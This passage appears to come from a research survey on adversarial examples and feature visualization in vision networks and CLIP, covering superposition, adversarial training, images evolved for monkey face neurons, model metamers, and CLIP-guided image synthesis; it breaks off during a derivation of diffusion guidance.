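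Because feature directions overlap, a feature i with strength a_i and direction f_i also appears to activate feature j by a_i⟨f_i, f_j⟩, where the angle brackets measure the overlap. On an ordinary image, few features are active and the network can suppress these small errors. An attacker can slightly activate hundreds of unrelated features, choosing each change so that the errors add up instead of cancelling. For example, if 400 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05 and the attacker raises each by 0.05, together they raise "cat" by 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, though each contributes only 0.0025.

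*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported this connection in small artificial networks but left open how much it explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested it further in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks packed more of them into the same space and generally became easier to attack. Training the networks against attacks made them store fewer features and roughly halved the average overlap between them.

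Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they used sparse autoencoders and assumed that more superposition makes a layer's activity harder to reconstruct. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately. Clean images activated an average of 126 autoencoder features in the ordinary network's last stage, while images altered by a multi-step attack activated 351. A weaker, one-step attack barely changed the number of active features.

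The evidence that superposition causes fragility is strong in the small networks, where the researchers could change superposition and measure the result. In ResNet18 they could only change robustness and look for signs of superposition, so they cannot say how much of the fragility superposition explains. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also connects superposition to fragility, using toy networks and public datasets.

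If superposition is the main cause, the static in a maximizing input consists largely of patterns for other concepts, which raise the score only because their directions overlap with the target's. That would be an error in the learned concept, but it would also explain the retraining experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack encodes combinations of features that are useful in their own right, so a new network can learn from them. They did not test this by retraining, and it is unclear why networks with different random starts would have the same overlaps.

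### Predictive patterns that are not about the object

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that the choice between real features and random noise leaves out a third possibility. Some patterns may be processing artifacts, which arise systematically from the interaction between an instrument and the world. In this sense the instrument is the network, so the pattern would be there whatever search an experimenter used. (An artifact of the search method, such as a checkerboard, is a different thing.)

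Buckner's examples include the Doppler effect. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself doesn't change. The shift is reproducible and useful for measuring the train's speed, but anyone who took it for a property of the horn would be wrong. In another example, a sum of smooth waves approximates a sudden jump in a signal. The sum overshoots next to the jump, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower without removing it. The overshoot accurately shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height there. In a recording of a heartbeat, it could help to measure the heart rate but mislead someone who needs the voltage to set a pacemaker.

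Non-robust features might be like this, predicting a label without describing the animal in the photograph, though Buckner does not claim that they are. They could also be real patterns that human perception misses, as people miss colour differences in plumage that some birds see. To find out, Buckner recommends classifying the features, learning which network designs produce each type, and checking whether very different methods find the same ones. The results so far are mixed. Classifiers with different architectures can learn from the same alterations, which is evidence against an accident of one design. But attacks fail to carry over to other training tasks, which suggests that ordinary classifier training creates some of the patterns.

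The distinction matters most when someone optimizes for the pattern. Suppose a buyer wants the highest-pitched horn and chooses by the pitch heard from a platform. At ordinary train speeds, the heard pitch is reasonably good evidence of the horn's own pitch. But a search over all possible trains will eventually turn up an ordinary horn on an extremely fast approaching train, because the train's speed raises the heard pitch without changing the horn's own pitch.

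Even a pattern that does belong to cats in photographs can fail this way. The altered dog in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues contains a feature that predicts "cat", but it is still a picture of a dog. The retraining result is a good reason not to call the network's use of that feature a blunder, but the network's answer is still wrong. When an AI searches for the highest score, a real feature that people don't use can therefore be as dangerous as a meaningless one.

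### What training against attacks changes

Adversarial training tries to remove the network's dependence on fragile patterns. Before each update, the program searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image with the correct label. If L is the error, the goal is to find weights that minimize

E[max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(x + δ, y)].

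Ilyas and colleagues used seven gradient steps to find each change. In the earlier example with two measurements, this training would make the classifier rely more on the visible one.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues ran gradient ascent without regularization on units in the last layer before the class scores. The resulting images usually looked meaningless or hardly differed from the starting image when the network was an ordinary one, but showed recognizable features when it was adversarially trained. Maximizing a given unit in the adversarially trained network produced the same concept from different starting images, including noise, and that concept also appeared in the photographs that activated the unit most.

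A second test adjusted one image until a network responded to it in nearly the same way as to a target image. With an ordinary network, the result still looked like the starting image, but with the robust network it resembled the target, even when the target belonged to a class missing from the training data. The image changes in these searches were much larger than the tiny ones used in training.

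This partly avoids the dilemma of the prior. Nothing in the search favours natural images, so the recognizable content in the resulting images must come from the network. But people supplied an assumption during training, when they decided which changes the network should ignore. Engstrom and colleagues therefore describe robustness as a prior on what the network learns. The images can show what a robust network responds to, but not what an ordinary network would have learned from the same photographs.

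### Whether a discriminator can generate

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same idea to generate whole objects. They fitted a normal distribution to the photographs in each class and drew a blurry starting image from it. They then raised the class score by gradient ascent while keeping the image within a fixed distance of the start. The method produced varied, recognizable pictures of ImageNet classes, even though the classifier was only 45% accurate.

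They compared the pictures with those from BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently and the images are varied. The robust classifier's pictures scored 259.0, BigGAN's 233.1 and real photographs 331.9. The robust classifier did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real photographs as a group. Lower is better on this measure, and it scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to make other classifiers confident too, so the Inception Score overstates their quality.

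Jacob Cannell's claim that a discriminator holds too little information to generate realistic images is too strong as a general rule. Adversarial training adds no generative model and no new photographs, yet it allows a classifier to produce recognizable animals and objects. The starting images helped, because they already had the typical colours and layout of the class. Other researchers have obtained recognizable pictures from CLIP without adversarial training, by searching at several resolutions at once. All these pictures are still less realistic than a good generator's, which supports a weaker version of Cannell's claim.

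The experiments only partly meet Nate Soares's challenge. They used ImageNet classes and everyday scenes, not human faces, and the distance limit prevented a search for the highest score across all images. A robust classifier can still learn the wrong thing. When Santurkar and colleagues used one to turn horses into zebras, it changed the background instead of the animal, presumably because the background was enough to tell the two classes apart. Training against small attacks would not correct this, because a background is hard to alter invisibly.

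Guidance from a robust classifier can also improve a diffusion model's images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compared images made from the same random start, some guided by an ordinary classifier and others by a robust one. It reported that the robust classifier gave more informative gradients and better images.

Widely used vision models are still far from robust, as the attacks of 2025 and 2026 on a vision transformer and DINOv3 showed. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 found that better knowledge of networks' internals had helped both attackers and defenders, without clearly helping one side more. Adversarial training makes models more robust, but in the CIFAR-10 experiment it also lowered accuracy on untouched photographs from 95.3% to 90.8%. If Gorton and Lewis are right about superposition, part of that loss is unavoidable,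 because a network that keeps its features further apart can represent fewer of them.

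## Images that maximize face cells, and how people read fooling images

Quintin Pope predicted that an image optimized for the human brain's face-detecting circuitry would look strange too. Nobody can run gradient ascent on a living brain, but researchers have searched for the images that most excite single neurons in monkeys or a model of the human face area. Psychologists have also studied how people interpret images designed to fool machines.

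### Exaggerated signals in animals

Animals sometimes prefer an exaggerated imitation, called a supernormal stimulus, to the real thing. The best-known examples come from Niko Tinbergen's work in the mid-twentieth century. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. Tinbergen found that they peck even more at a thin red rod with white bands, which looks very little like a gull. An oystercatcher will try to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of its own.

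These responses are errors on extreme inputs. Pecking at red, contrasting things works well in a nest, where the only such thing is a bill, and the species never encountered painted rods as it evolved. But Tinbergen chose the models by hand and tried only a few, so they may be far weaker than the strongest possible stimulus.

Caricatures exaggerate human faces in a similar way, by moving them further from the average face. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* (2023) reports that very extreme caricatures activate brain regions that respond to objects, perhaps because the brain no longer treats them only as faces.

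### Images evolved for single neurons

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) automated the search with an evolutionary algorithm that scored each image by a neuron's firing rate. They recorded from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a region that helps recognize objects.

1. Start with 40 random grey textures. Each has a code of 4,096 numbers, which an image generator turns into a picture.
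2. Show each picture to the monkey for a tenth of a second and count how often the neuron fires.
3. Keep the ten most effective codes and make 30 new ones by combining and randomly changing codes from the last round, with a preference for effective ones.
4. Repeat for up to 250 rounds, which takes one to three hours.

Although the generator was trained on photographs, many of its codes produce patterns that don't resemble any object, as *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021) explains.

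Firing increased significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. In 25 experiments, the best evolved picture and the best natural one caused significantly different amounts of firing, and the evolved picture caused more in 24 of them. In parts of the cortex that prefer faces, the evolved picture for one recording site had a tan patch with two large black dots side by side and a lighter area below. The picture for another site had a single black dot on a tan background, possibly an eye.

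Ponce and colleagues suggest that a neuron may measure some quantity that distinguishes things in the monkey's surroundings, and that the evolved pictures have more of it than anything a monkey would normally see. The classifier for two classes on a line behaved similarly, in that its score kept rising far beyond the data. The evolved pictures are still evidence about how the neurons respond to ordinary photographs. In three monkeys, photographs that AlexNet represented as similar to an evolved picture caused more firing than dissimilar ones did.

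### Whether the images look like faces

Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, asked people to judge pictures evolved in this way. They selected 39 pictures from recordings of face neurons, defined as neurons that fired at least three times as strongly for faces as for other objects. The evolved pictures activated these neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did.

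Because the generator cannot produce photorealistic images, the researchers also had it redraw some photographs of faces. Online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second. One group said whether the picture contained a face, and another rated its "faceness" from 1 to 5.

| Pictures | Answers that there was a face | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
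| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other things | 5% | 1.2 |

Among natural images, face neurons tended to fire more for pictures that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. The evolved pictures did not follow this pattern. One neuron fired 26 times a second above its background rate for human faces and 64 times a second for its evolved pictures. When people described one of those pictures in a single word, only 19% wrote "face".

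The neurons belonged to monkeys and the judges were human, so the pictures might look more like faces to a monkey. "Monkey" was indeed the most common description of the pictures evolved for face neurons, at 14%. But people rated photographs of monkey faces at least 3, so a clear monkey face should have scored well above 1.6. Bardon and colleagues note that the brain may represent the category "face" in the joint activity of many neurons even if no single neuron does.

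The choice of generator also affects which picture a search finds. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches at once for the same recording site. One used a generator similar to the one in the earlier experiments, which tends to produce textures, and the other used BigGAN, which produces realistic objects. For sites in the inferotemporal cortex, the two searches ended with pictures that activated the site about equally well. For one site, the first generator produced a brown curved surface, and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass with a similar curve in its neck.

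An abstract picture from one generator is therefore weak evidence that a neuron responds more to abstract pictures than to realistic ones, but much better evidence that it can respond without the whole object. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) reports a similar conclusion from photographs of objects in which people see a face. Face cells responded to these photographs mainly because of individual parts, such as the dark holes in a leather belt, and the parts did not have to be arranged like a face.

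### A model of the human face area

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* comes closest to testing Pope's prediction for humans. Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent used a brain model to search for images that maximize the average predicted activity at 104 points in the fusiform face area, minus the average over the rest of the cortex. The subtraction discourages images that excite the whole brain.

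All five random starts produced parts of faces, but the arrangement varied. The parts included eye-like regions, the ridge of a nose, and the outline of a mouth or jaw. The best image had a predicted activation of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a line drawing of one and −0.020 for random noise. The researchers tested only one photograph, and a search through thousands might find one with a much higher activation.

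Bladon and Bent deliberately used no image generator, so the faces cannot have come from a learned prior. They still regularized the search somewhat, using coarse greyscale images and a small penalty on strong waves. When they allowed colour, the activation rose only slightly, to 0.343, but the image gained a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture. They regard this texture as adversarial and consider the greyscale result a better measure of the response to faces, despite its lower activation.

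The image that produced the strongest activation was not clearly the most face-like of the five. The published set replaces one of the five with the clearest face the method produced, which makes the results look slightly more face-like than they were.

The activations are also predicted, not measured, but such predictions can be accurate. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (2023) describes experiments in which real neurons responded to synthesized images about as strongly as a model had predicted. Bladon and Bent leave testing their own images on real neurons to future work.

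The images that maximize the human face area's response look much more like faces than those from single monkey neurons. One possible reason is that a whole region contains cells with different preferences, so an image needs several parts of a face to raise the average response. Pope's prediction is right about single face neurons in monkeys, at least with one kind of generator. For the human face area, the evidence so far suggests that the maximizing images are rearranged faces, which are odd but less alien than most fooling images.

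### How people label fooling images

A face neuron is comparable to a unit inside a network. The fairest comparison with a classifier's final answer is a person's considered judgement.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 of the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. Participants saw two labels, the network's actual answer and a random alternative, and guessed which one the network had chosen. They were right 74% of the time. People also did better than chance when the alternative was the network's second choice, when all 48 labels were available, and when the images looked like television static. Asking "What is this?" instead of asking them to guess the network's answer made almost no difference.

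In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) argued that this agreement was much weaker than it sounded. In the task with 48 labels, for example, Zhou and Firestone reported that about 90% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance, but matching it on only two of the 48 images was enough to be counted. By the same method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have been counted. The average participant matched the machine on about five images, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half of the 48.

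Dujmović and colleagues then varied the alternative labels. For example, an orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" appeared with the labels "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit an orange curve equally well. The first four rows of the table show average agreement in Zhou and Firestone's experiments, and the rest come from the later study.

| Task | Agreement with the network | Chance |
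|---|---|---|
| Patterned image: network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Patterned image: network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Patterned image: any of 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Label: choose among eight static images | 29% | 12.5% |
| Ten patterned images: three random alternatives | 49.8% | 25% |
| The same ten: three alternatives that fit the image | 28.5% | 25% |
| Label: choose among three newly made static images | at chance | 33% |

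Agreement depended just as much on the choice of image. For the same ten classes, it was well above chance for the fooling images that looked most like their class and below chance for those that looked least like it, although the network was equally confident about both.

The test with fitting alternatives is hard for people because the experimenter picks three labels that suit the image as well as the right one does. But the network had the same labels to choose from, along with hundreds of others, and still chose "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. The two studies are compatible if many patterned images contain something typical of the class, such as a colour or a curve, that lets people rule out unrelated labels but isn't enough to identify the object.

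Zhou and Firestone explain the remaining disagreement by distinguishing looking like something from appearing to be it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. Classifiers have to choose a label from a fixed list and cannot make this distinction, so people who choose from the same list may give the same answer. This helps explain why a network labels an orange curve at all, but not why it is more confident about some patterns than about most real photographs of the class. The experiments asked people to choose labels, not to rank a pattern against a photograph. In the ratings collected by Bardon and colleagues, where people could express such a preference, real faces scored far higher than the evolved pictures.

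### Images that a network treats as equivalent

A network can also respond to an unrecognizable image as it does to a photograph when the image's score is not extreme. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system responds to in the same way. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light.

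They made metamers with the kind of matching search that Engstrom and colleagues had used on ordinary and robust networks. The search started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced the same activity as a photograph at one chosen stage. Since each stage depends only on the one before it, all later stages matched as well, including the final label. People then sorted the images into 16 categories.

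People recognized fewer of the metamers made from later stages of ten standard vision networks. For the last stages, their accuracy was close to chance, about 6%, while the networks still recognized the metamers as well as the original photographs. Two speech-recognition networks gave similar results, with metamers that sounded like noise. Neither training without labels nor training networks to rely less on texture solved the problem.

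Adversarial training made late-stage metamers much easier to recognize, though they were still harder to recognize than photographs. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search also helped, but less. Among adversarially trained networks, those more resistant to attack did not reliably produce more recognizable metamers.

Metamers show that networks and people also disagree about images with ordinary scores, which maximized inputs cannot show. A metamer of an ordinary photograph of a dog gets nearly the same "dog" score as the photograph. It also passes part of the test that Geirhos and colleagues proposed, because from the chosen stage onwards it produces activity in the network that matches the activity for a natural image. An image can therefore match a natural image in late layers and still make no sense to a person. Because the searches all began with noise, they show that such images exist,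 but not how common they are among all the images a network treats as equivalent.

Feather and colleagues found that people were better at recognizing metamers that other networks also recognized, which suggests that much of what makes metamers look strange to people comes from quirks of individual networks. But agreement between networks doesn't guarantee that people will see the same thing. Dujmović and colleagues tested patterned images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way, and people still chose that label less often than chance when the alternative labels fitted the image.

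None of these experiments searches for a person's own fooling images as thoroughly as gradient ascent searches a network. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, did find that small changes designed to mislead machines also influence people's perception. In an earlier experiment that Dujmović and colleagues cite, such changes lowered people's accuracy by less than 10% when the images appeared for about 70 milliseconds. *MAME* (2026) proposes a more direct approach, using people's responses to guide a search for metamers. Even so, a person can answer only a limited number of questions and may change their mind, whereas a frozen network gives the same image the same score however long the search continues.

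## Images made by maximizing agreement with CLIP

CLIP is a network that scores how well a picture matches any caption. OpenAI released it in January 2021, and within days people were searching for pictures that would raise its score for a phrase of their choice. The phrase can describe anything, such as a purple lemon or a painting by an imaginary artist, so CLIP's maximized images cover a much wider range of concepts than those of a classifier with a fixed list of categories.

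### How CLIP scores a picture

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder g turns a picture x into a vector, with 512 numbers in some versions. The text encoder f turns a caption c into a vector of the same length. The score is their cosine similarity,

s(x, c) = g(x) · f(c) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖f(c)‖),

which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. Training handles the pairs in batches. It raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers the similarity between that image and the other captions in the batch. If s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, the error for image i is

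−log [exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ)],

where τ controls how much small differences count. A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way.

Only differences between scores affect this error. If τ is 0.01, for example, a caption that scores 0.05 higher than another is about 148 (e^5) times as probable. A good match doesn't need a score near 1, and in practice scores about 0.3. Training also never sets the score of an image unlike anything in the batches.

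CLIP has successors that work in a similar way, such as SigLIP 2. Versions of SigLIP 2 took the top nine places in a comparison of image encoders in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). *RADIO1D* (2026) lists Qwen3-VL, a Chinese model that answers questions about images, among the systems that use SigLIP 2.

### Steering a generator with CLIP

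The blog post *Alien Dreams* traces the early history of these pictures. A couple of weeks after CLIP's release, Ryan Murdock published Big Sleep, a program that searches the latent space of BigGAN for the image that best fits a phrase. In April 2021, Murdock and Katherine Crowson began using a newer generator, VQGAN, which represents an image as a grid of vectors from a fixed codebook. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues describe the method in *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022) and credit Murdock with developing a very similar one at the same time.

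1. Choose a prompt, such as "an astronaut in the style of van Gogh", and compute its vector with the text encoder.
2. Start from random noise, encode it as a latent z, and have the generator turn z into an image.
3. Take many random crops of the image. Flip, tilt or recolour each one and add a little noise.
4. Compute a vector for every crop and average their distances from the prompt's vector.
5. Work backwards through CLIP and the generator to find how the average changes with z, then move z a small step that reduces it. Both networks stay frozen.
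6. Have the generator turn the new z into an image and return to step 3. The main experiments ran for 400 rounds.

The crops let the search work on the details of a larger picture as well as the whole, since CLIP accepts only small images, often 224 pixels square. The gradient from a single view is very noisy, so the search also uses crops to average over many views. Cropping and tilting seldom change what a picture shows, so the average keeps the part of the gradient that the views share.

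These methods use a generator because searching over pixels usually fails. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that a pixel search produces mainly noise with an ordinary CLIP model, but recognizable features with one trained to resist small adversarial changes to images. Even with VQGAN as the generator, images had patches of unwanted texture until Crowson and colleagues added a penalty on large values in z.

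People rated from 1 to 5 how well the resulting images fitted 12 prompts. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6 and the best of three competing systems averaged 3.3, even though the competing systems could be judged on the best of five images. The comparison used small public versions of those systems, and the VQGAN-CLIP team chose the prompts. Still, searching a generator's possible images for a higher CLIP score clearly produced what people had asked for.

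### CLIP's errors and the generator's

Some of the pictures repeat an object across the frame. Averaging scores over crops encourages this. Suppose a crop with a dog in it scores 0.30 and a crop without one scores 0.15. If a picture has one dog and 40% of the crops contain it, the average is 0.21, but a picture with a dog in every crop averages 0.30. Crowson and colleagues found that randomly shifting, resizing and rotating the crops reduced the duplicates, so the search procedure is at least partly responsible. CLIP can also distinguish one object from several. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found CLIP neurons that respond to duplicates and differ according to how many there are.

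Other pictures contain the prompt as text. For prompts such as "peas" and "police", VQGAN-CLIP drew the letters along with the thing. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) describes a test that changed only CLIP's vectors, using one projection that removes information about spelling and another that emphasizes it. With spelling removed, the pictures still showed the right concept, but the legible words were replaced by a texture a little like writing. With spelling emphasized, the pictures contained imperfect but readable words. Since the generator stayed the same, the letters must come from CLIP.

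Experiments on photographs confirm this. Goh and colleagues found that many CLIP neurons respond to a concept in any form. For example, one neuron responds to Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and the written word "spider". They then wrote a short text eight times over each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often a simple classifier built on CLIP changed its answer to the intended wrong label.

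| Text added | Intended label | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) traces this behaviour to training captions that repeat words visible in the image. Text in a picture does help predict such captions, so the network learned a real pattern in its training data, but relying on that text is still an error when someone uses the score to find a picture of peas.

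The problem persists in newer models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models where misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26%. Much of the effect in CLIP comes from particular attention heads, which are components that move information between parts of an image. *Dyslexify* (2025) proposes suppressing the components responsible without retraining the model, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) does this without labelled examples.

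A third kind of error is attaching a property to the wrong object. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, optimized an image for "A big dog chasing a small kitten" and got a big kitten chasing a small dog. They used no generator, so the error can't have come from one. One image is weak evidence of a problem in CLIP, but tests with real photographs also suggest one. In an earlier experiment that they cite, CLIP labelled a yellow lemon "purple" when it was beside a purple eggplant. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports that models like CLIP do only slightly better than chance on Winoground, where two captions use the same words in different orders and each fits a different image.

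Contrastive training does little to teach CLIP which property belongs to which object. A batch of random captions that includes one about a big dog and a small kitten will almost never include one about a small dog and a big kitten, so CLIP can usually pick the right caption using only the objects and properties mentioned.

SigLIP 2 has the same weakness. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes tests that use descriptions of how objects relate to each other. At complexity level 3, SigLIP 2 was right 34% of the time when it could handle the parts of a description independently, but 19% when it had to handle them jointly. At level 5 the figures were 25% and 9%. CE-CLIP, a variant of CLIP, did better on the joint tests, so having two separate encoders does not make the error inevitable. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) also reports improvements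 from training a model to match individual concepts in a caption as well as the whole caption.

Users also found that adding "rendered in unreal engine" to a prompt made the pictures look much more realistic. Unreal Engine is software for making video games, and CLIP had probably seen many polished game images with that caption. Adding "trending on artstation", which refers to a website for artists, had a similar effect. Since only the words changed, the improvement came through CLIP's score. The generator sets the style when the prompt doesn't, so pictures from Big Sleep tend to look painted, while those from VQGAN look more like sculptures.

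This is hardly an error. Goh and colleagues found neurons that respond to particular artistic styles, and Crowson and colleagues ran pictures made in the style of six artists through Google's reverse image search. In every case, the most similar image was a real painting by the right artist. The style words do show that an image can score high for "a hut in a blizzard" without being a good picture of one, so people who wanted quality had to add it to the objective themselves.

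### One image for many captions

*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for a single image that scores highly for many captions. The search maximizes the image's lowest score, so matching only a few captions very well isn't enough. In one experiment, the captions were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings. CLIP gave the paintings scores between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own captions. An image made by gradient ascent from noise scored at least 0.54 for all ten captions.

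No picture can represent both the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica* better than the paintings themselves, so this case hardly needs a human judge. Freiberger and colleagues then targeted 25 ImageNet classes and counted how many real photographs of those classes scored lower than the optimized image. They used three search methods, one of which needed no gradients.

| Search | Scores for the ten titles | Photographs outscored | Same image after the repair | New image made after the repair |
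|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent from noise | 0.54–0.55 | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Evolution through an image decoder | 0.32–0.38 | 97.92% | 1.3% | 38.6% |
| Gradient ascent close to an existing image | 0.45–0.49 | 99.76% | 1.9% | 44.6% |

Such images are possible because CLIP puts pictures and captions in different regions of its vector space, a separation known as the modality gap. A photograph's vector never gets very close to its caption's, but an optimized image can have a vector in the region where captions lie. Suppose the vectors for ten captions all have a similarity of ρ with one another. The vector midway between them has a similarity with each of

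√[(1 + 9ρ)/10].

If ρ is 0.3, this is 0.61, about twice the score of a well-matched photograph. An image with that vector would score higher on every caption than the photograph that matches the caption. It should also score well on captions that the search never used. The image made by gradient ascent from noise outscored an average of 87% of the photographs in the other 975 ImageNet classes. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to related class names, but features common to all captions may also contribute.

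The repair in the table moves the image and caption vectors towards each other by a fixed amount. It made the old images almost useless, which supports the explanation. It worked much less well against a new search, which found an image that still outscored 63% of the photographs. Freiberger and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to tell unaltered photographs from images made by gradient ascent close to an existing image. The classifier was right 99% of the time on new examples of the same two kinds.

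The original SigLIP was vulnerable too. It was trained to classify each image-caption pair as a match or a mismatch, instead of only ranking captions against each other, so the relative scoring in CLIP's training can't be the whole cause. These results are some of the clearest evidence of an error at the extreme, because very different searches all find images that CLIP ranks above nearly every real example.

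### Searching without a generator

Kazemi and colleagues optimized the pixels directly, using many randomly tilted, recoloured and noisy copies of the image at once. They penalized differences between neighbouring pixels and gradually raised the resolution from 64 to 128 and then 224 pixels. The results were often recognizable, and included a panda mixing chemicals and the faces of well-known actors. CLIP models trained on about 400 million image-text pairs produced much better pictures than models trained on 12 or 15 million, although the datasets also differed in other ways.

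The pictures also showed stereotypes. Of 100 images optimized for "A successful student in university", another CLIP model classified 98 as showing a man. For a nurse in a children's ward, it classified all 100 as showing a woman. These counts may overstate CLIP's bias, because a search for the maximum can turn a slight association with men into images that nearly all show men, just as the most probable sequence for the biased coin is all heads. The second CLIP model may share the first one's bias.

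Some harmless prompts produced sexual images. When the prompt was one actress's name, an automatic filter flagged 94 of 100 images made with OpenAI's model and 43 of those made with a model trained on a public dataset. Kazemi and colleagues take this as evidence of what was in the training data, but caution that the behaviour may not appear in ordinary use of CLIP.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got more natural-looking pictures by searching at many resolutions simultaneously. They write the image as

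I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r)),

where P_r is a picture r pixels wide, r runs from 1 to 224, and each P_r is enlarged to full size before the sum. The tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the layers at once to raise the score.

This favours broad shapes. If enlarging the 8 × 8 layer just copies each value over a block of 28 × 28 pixels, the gradient for that value is the sum of the gradients for 784 pixels. When those gradients are all equal, the block changes 784 times as fast as it would through the full-size layer alone. When they alternate in sign, as in a checkerboard, they cancel and the coarse value doesn't change. Static can still enter through the fine layers, but broad changes happen much faster, and the search lasts only 100 steps.

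In a comparison of three versions, optimizing the pixels directly produced static. Adding random shifts, noise and an average over three CLIP models produced some structure, and adding the layers as well produced a coherent picture. Fort and Whitaker report that neither the layers nor the random changes were enough alone, but that together they worked with a single CLIP model. The pictures include volcanic eruptions, Cambridge on a winter night, and national flags that are recognizable but far from perfect.

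Fort and Whitaker also note that the strength of the waves in their images falls with frequency, as it does in photographs. The layers themselves favour low frequencies, so this pattern is weaker evidence about CLIP than it seems. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much of the pattern comes from the layers.

But the layers can't explain the volcanoes, because nothing in a stack of blank grids specifies a plume of ash. That knowledge must come from CLIP. In another test, Fort and Whitaker replaced the prompt with the vector of an existing picture and searched for an image that matched it. CLIP had reduced the picture from 150,528 numbers to 512, yet the search recovered its main contents, colours and layout. The 512 numbers didn't have to hold every detail, because CLIP's weights also contain information about what such scenes look like.

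Jacob Cannell's claim that a discriminator holds too little information to generate realistic images therefore looks doubtful for CLIP, even without adversarial training. It may be closer to the truth for a classifier with few categories. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) reports that images are much easier to reconstruct from CLIP than from an ordinary classifier at the same depth, possibly because CLIP has to retain more of the image to match many different captions. Fort and Whitaker present their results only as images, without ratings of realism. They also found that some CLIP models generated very poor images for no obvious reason.

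The method also doesn't correct CLIP's errors. Fort and Whitaker often subtracted a fraction of the score for "Optical Character Recognition" to keep the text of the prompt out of the picture, and a fraction of the score for "multiple exposure" to prevent several images from being stacked together. Pictures made this way don't maximize agreement with the prompt alone.

Like the Fourier method, the layers don't change any image's score, even without the corrections, and the full-size layer can still produce static. Fort and Whitaker describe the images that match a vector as a mixture of meaningful pictures and noise, and their method makes the search much more likely to end at a meaningful picture. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses their method on a newer model for this reason, since patterns that exploit one model's quirks seldom work on another.

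## Turning up guidance in diffusion models

Maximizing an image's CLIP score doesn't guarantee that the image stays realistic. Diffusion models allow more gradual control through guidance, which pushes the image towards a class or caption at each denoising step. The guidance scale w sets the strength of this push.

### With and without a classifier

At every noise level, a diffusion model estimates the gradient of log p(x). To produce images of class c, it needs the gradient of log p(x|c) instead. In Bayes' rule, log p(c) is the same for every image and so has no gradient, which leaves

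∇ log p(x|c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c|x).

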